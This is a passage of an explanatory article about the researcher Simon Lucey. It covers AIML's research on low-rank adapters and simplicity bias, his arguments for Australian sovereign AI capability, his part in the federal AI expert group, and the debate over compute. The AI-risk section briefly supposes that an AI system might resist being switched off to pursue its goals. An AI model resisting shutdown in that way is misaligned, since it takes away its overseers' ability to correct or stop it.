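*Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) also uses the sine, but to let a single low-rank matrix serve several tasks. Each task has its own ω, which turns the shared matrix into a different one for that task. Others at AIML have worked on the rank limit without Lucey. Paul Albert, a co-author of the compression paper, wrote *RandLoRA* (2025) with van den Hengel, Saratchandran and others. This method reaches full rank by combining random matrices.

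### Training models to use different clues

Lucey's joint paper with van den Hengel concerned the reliability of neural networks. When two clues predict a label equally well, a network tends to learn the simpler one and ignore the other, a tendency called the simplicity bias. For example, if many training photographs show birds against blue sky, a network may learn to rely on the sky instead of the bird's shape. The problem goes unnoticed until the network fails to recognise a bird on the ground.

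Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many models at once and penalised them for relying on the same clues. The models usually share one large network that turns an image into a list of features, h, and each adds a small classifier g of its own. Training minimises

Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

The first sum is the ordinary training error of all the models. In the second, the gradient ∇gᵢ(hₖ) measures how model i's score for its preferred answer would change if each feature of training image k changed slightly, so it shows which features the model relies on. The product of two gradients is large when two models rely on the same features in the same way. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

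For their first experiment, Teney and colleagues made collages of four small pictures and gave each collage one of two labels. In training, any of the four pictures was enough to determine the label. In each test, only one picture was informative, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 models on each test. The last column shows the accuracy of the same kind of network when only that picture was informative during training.

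| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Diverse training | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Small colour photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

With ordinary training, all 32 models used the digit and ignored the rest, even though each started from different random weights. The penalty produced models that used each of the other pictures, but the best score on the photograph was only 61.7%, even with 96 models.

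The improvements on more realistic images were smaller. In one test, the models had to recognise activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on pictures of rock climbing. The best of 64 models scored 67.1%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training, but two existing methods reached 67.0%. In another test, models were trained on three of four styles (paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches) and tested on the fourth. The best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

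In all these tests the researchers picked the best model using the test results, which nobody can do in real use. They did the same for ordinary training, so the comparison is fair, but the scores are those that a perfect choice of model would achieve. In a further check that avoided part of this problem, they took the models that had done best on paintings and, without choosing again, used them to detect horses and people in a separate collection of images. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their method scored 79.7, compared with 74.6 for ordinary training and 76.3 for the best alternative method.

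Teney and colleagues argue that no training method can remove the need to choose between models, because the original images do not show whether "bird" refers to the animal or the sky. Someone has to supply that information, for example by labelling a few images from the new setting or checking which parts of an image each model uses. Their method allows this to wait until after training. It also needs little computing power, because the added classifiers are small, and the researchers ran every experiment on one laptop.

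The collection may not contain a good model. With too few models, a single model may mix reliable and misleading clues, and with too many, the reliable clues may be split among several. In September 2022 the researchers added a note to the paper saying they had since extended the method to need fewer models.

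## His case for Australian AI research and sovereign capability

Soon after arriving in Adelaide, Lucey began arguing that Australia should create AI as well as buy it. He made the case piece by piece, in interviews, speeches and short essays. He started with the weaknesses of the Australian economy, added national security, and concluded that a smaller country can afford to compete through research into why AI works.

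### Industry, jobs and universities

After his move in October 2020, Lucey told the website The Brilliant that "Australia is a low-complexity economy," meaning that it makes too few kinds of things. In May 2022 he told a government technology conference that Canberra was spending too little on AI and should favour technologies that help many sectors at once (Arboleda, 2022, *Australian Govt. not sufficiently investing enough in artificial intelligence*).

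In a January 2024 essay, *Innovation needs to create value*, Lucey wrote that Australia ranked 79th in the world for economic complexity, behind Chile and Kazakhstan. He also wrote that the average company in the ASX 200, an index of large listed companies, spent 3% of its revenue on research and development, half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He feared that Australians were becoming "AI adopters, and not AI creators".

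A low ranking does not show that an economy is failing. In his *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture* in August 2026, Andrew Charlton, the federal assistant minister for science and technology, pointed out that exporting raw materials had made Australians some of the richest people in the world. But he thought AI would be different, and his reasons support Lucey's position better than the ranking does. Australia owned the ore but does not own the chips or the models, and by his rough estimate, only about 15 cents of each dollar paid to a leading AI company goes on electricity and data centre buildings, the parts that Australia can easily supply.

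Lucey also expected AI to create jobs. The Brilliant reports his claim that each "knowledge job" in AI typically leads to four or five more, but cites no source. He told the University of Adelaide (2023) that office work would change before manual work, because robots still struggle to pick up unfamiliar objects. He called fears of job losses "largely unfounded", arguing that ageing countries need higher productivity and that automation could bring back industries that had left for cheap labour. But an automated factory could return without most of its old jobs, so the return of these industries is a stronger reason to expect more output than more employment.

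His proposals for universities drew on his years in Pittsburgh. He wanted more researchers to split their time between a university and a company, as he had done at Argo AI and has done again since September 2026. He wrote that public universities cannot match technology companies' salaries, but that shared posts let them keep some of the best people. He also admired Stanford University's programmes in which companies pay a small membership fee for contact with researchers and students.

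Lucey believed that people and companies should work close together. In an undated essay written while he was director, he credited the Lot Fourteen district with bringing top researchers together with hard problems from industry. But he also wanted the community to be open, and told The Brilliant that the world's best researchers should keep coming to Adelaide while Australia's best went abroad.

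Lucey proposed requiring state and federal governments to buy a fixed percentage of their AI products from Australian suppliers. He argued that new companies need a well-known first customer, and that a government can be one. As a precedent, he cited a Californian tax credit from the early 1980s that led Apple to put computers in 9,000 schools. This is a weak precedent for a purchasing quota, because the state gave Apple a tax break and did not have to buy anything.

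### Sovereignty and foundational research

In April 2022 AIML and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank, published a report by 16 authors, including Australia's chief defence scientist. At the launch, Lucey said that defence, cybersecurity and the protection of elections from false information were "increasingly dependent on AI", and described a global arms race in these areas, according to the University of Adelaide's *Tech and defence experts call to build ‘AI Australia’*. The report concluded that Australia had to build its own research capability or fall behind.

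In 2023 Lucey also said that leaving AI to other countries would be "catastrophic", because AI would affect even how democracies run, and countries that didn't help develop it would have little say over its values. He thought Australia could gain influence by working with allies, as it does in foreign policy. In October 2024, at a public lecture with the former prime minister Julia Gillard, he added that AI, unlike earlier technologies, needs Australian data. He called this "a sovereign issue, not just an economic one", according to the University of Adelaide's *‘AI is the technology of the century’* (2024).

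None of these statements calls for an Australian rival to ChatGPT. In July 2024, however, van den Hengel asked a Senate committee to support a national language model developed in Australia and trained on Australian data, according to the University of Adelaide's *AI is the technology of our time* (2024).

By 2022, Lucey had accepted that Australia could not outspend the United States or China. He cited an estimate that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost US$4.6 million to train, already more than most companies could afford.

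Lucey proposed looking for better methods. He compared deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to a cake recipe that works even though the cook doesn't know why the cake rises. He thought that understanding why deep learning works would lead to more efficient systems. In 2023 he said that self-driving cars still could not drive like a person after millions of hours of driving, while a 17-year-old in South Australia needs about 75 hours of practice.

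At the Gillard lecture he named foundational AI, responsible AI and AI for science as the fields where Australia could get "more bang for our buck". In August 2025 he gave a talk on foundational AI. According to the abstract published by ATSE, he would argue that this research, by reducing AI's need for data and power, offered Australia a cost-effective way to take a leading role and would strengthen the country's sovereign capability.

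Lucey seems to have said little in public about the 2026 sovereignty debate. In his September statement on leaving Adelaide University, he thanked his colleagues but did not discuss policy.

### AI risk and the federal expert group

Lucey discussed AI risk most fully in the 2023 interview. He thought people who fear an AI takeover are imagining what they would do if they were superintelligent. "That's a human projection," he said. He repeated the point at the Gillard lecture, where he called machine intelligence "a very different type of intelligence".

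This answers only part of the worry. A system would not need human ambitions to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the system stops running. Lucey did not discuss this version of the argument in the interview, but he praised research on aligning AI with human values and said it would "drive it forward".

He was more concerned about people using AI for the wrong things. ChatGPT was good for drafting a letter to a student, he said, but dangerous for advice about one's love life. He wanted humans to remain involved in high-risk decisions, such as those in surgery and legal defence, and supported legal guardrails. He did not want Australia to stop developing AI, because other countries and "bad actors" would continue.

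In February 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, appointed Lucey and 11 others to a temporary Artificial Intelligence Expert Group. The group, which included lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists, was to advise the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability, including possible rules for high-risk uses of AI. Lucey told the University of Adelaide that the government had realised "we have to put some frameworks in place".

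The group first met on 2 February 2024 and was due to finish on 30 June, but the government extended its term to the end of September. That month the government published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails. Organisations developing or using high-risk AI would have to manage risks, test their systems before and after release, allow human intervention, tell people when AI was involved, and give them a way to challenge decisions. The paper also offered a choice between amending existing laws, passing a framework law and passing a separate AI Act. A voluntary standard came out at the same time.

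The group's influence on the paper is hard to judge. InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* says the experts led the work, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources says only that it developed the guardrails "in consultation with" them. Neither identifies what Lucey contributed.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government abandoned the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*. Kimberlee Weatherall had served on the expert group with Lucey.

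The government also dropped a planned permanent advisory body meant to build on the group's work, according to SmartCompany's *Australia's Planned AI Advisory Body Has Been Scrapped* (2025). Bello y Villarino and Fraser's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, another former member, warned in early 2026 that the lack of guardrails put young people at risk. Lucey does not appear to have commented publicly on either decision.

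### Can better methods make up for less computing power?

Lucey's argument depends on better methods being very valuable, and there is good evidence that they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a given result two years later with about one thirty-sixth of the computing. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure.

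But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments, so a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas. Kaplan's article therefore gives stronger support to Lucey's claim that methods matter than to the claim that they are cheap to discover. Lucey said in 2023 that models had stayed "remarkably similar" since 2017–18 and that the dramatic change had been in data and computing, which is in tension with his later emphasis on methods.

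Others treat computing power as decisive. *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, published in ASPI's *The Strategist* in March 2026, attributes the lead of the United States and China to their scale and urges Australia to host data centres and AI training. Lucey could reply that some useful research needs very little computing power. The simplicity-bias experiments, for example, needed only a laptop, but testing whether such a method helps the largest models would take far more.

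The debate became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and the government later lifted the controls. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, in The Strategist, argued that the episode showed Australia needed its own model.

Olivia Shen disagreed in the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI*. She cited a forecast that training one leading model would cost more than US$1 billion by 2027, over 200 times Lucey's figure for GPT-3. She wrote that France, Japan, South Korea and others had invested billions without matching the best American or Chinese models, and that second-best models were a poor substitute in national security. She wanted Australia to press Washington for priority access and to invest in minerals,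 data centres and specialised data.

Lucey had said much the same about cost in 2022. Shen's point about security is harder for him to answer, because he based part of his case on defence and cybersecurity, where a country may need the best available system immediately, and foundational research cannot supply one at short notice. He could reply that Australia also needs experts who can judge whether an imported system is safe, though he has not made the argument in these terms. Shen herself wants Australia's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate foreign models.

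Hannah Merchant came closer to rejecting Lucey's own strategy in the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, published in August 2026. She gave two reasons against Australia betting on a new kind of AI that needs far less computing. Even a new approach would probably work better with more computing, talent and infrastructure, so the richest laboratories would still benefit most. It might also arrive after countries with access to today's best models had secured the economic and military advantages.

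She preferred "managed dependence", in which Australia would accept that it will rely on American AI and bargain for secure access. Australia would seek commitments from the US government, the AI companies and the owners of data centres. In return it could offer processed minerals, sites for computing, and expertise in evaluating AI for national security.

Lucey has partly answered the objection about time. In 2023 he compared AI to the early telegraph, which people used to make money before they understood the principles of communication. Information theory and computers came later. If AI is still at that stage, slow research could prove very valuable, but the comparison is much less reassuring if Merchant is right that transformative AI may be near.

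Her other objection is strong against a plan to overtake the leading laboratories, but Lucey's case does not depend on such a plan. Australians could use better methods to adapt models that others have released. Charlton said in August 2026 that the strongest open models, which anyone can download, were nearly as good as the best closed ones and cost about a third as much. He argued that a mid-sized organisation could use economical fine-tuning to make an open model better than a leading system at a narrow task. AIML's low-rank adapters are a method of this kind. Adapting open models would make Australians less dependent on any one supplier, though still not independent.

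The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) offers a way to describe this middle position. The institute rates 103 capabilities by how much control, access, choice and bargaining power a country has, and does not expect any country to lead in all of them.

The energy savings that Lucey promises are less certain. Charlton noted that the price of using AI was falling quickly but use was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising. Total energy use could also rise, even if each task needed less power.

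### What the government has done

By mid-2026 the government was using language much like Lucey's. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, warned against handing Australia's sovereignty to "foreign monopolies", according to The New Daily (2026). On 15 July he announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of national standards. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* (2026) describes this as a move from voluntary guidance to mandatory regulation. The standards, which the government plans to legislate in early 2027, cover energy, copyright, the workforce and national security, so they are broader than the guardrails Lucey advised on.

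The government's main policy, however, is to attract data centres and use them as leverage. It expects their owners to offer computing on favourable terms to Australian researchers, new companies and charities, and Charlton said ministers were working on making this compulsory. That would ease the shortage of computing that weakens Lucey's argument. But the Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* points out that the models and technical knowledge can remain overseas even when a data centre is in Australia.

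The government has done less for basic research. Charlton's list of existing support includes A$1 billion for critical technologies and a programme to move ideas from laboratories into companies, but nothing specifically for foundational AI. In July 2026 the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* welcomed the Office of AI but said coordination was not enough. The academy wanted more money for research, computing and skilled staff, noting that Australia's investment in research and development had been falling for over a decade. It also wanted specialised Australian models for problems such as bushfires and the health of the Great Barrier Reef. ATSE's *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) asked the government to make sovereign AI capability a national priority. Both academies represent researchers, who would benefit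 from such spending.

Lucey's purchasing quota has not become policy either. Charlton held a "Buy Australian AI" meeting in 2026 and said buying locally should become a habit, but he did not propose a fixed percentage. In October local technology companies and AI experts asked a Senate committee for stronger action, including a willingness to bypass free trade agreements to buy from Australian suppliers (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). Those agreements could also be an obstacle to a quota like Lucey's, a problem his 2024 essay does not mention.
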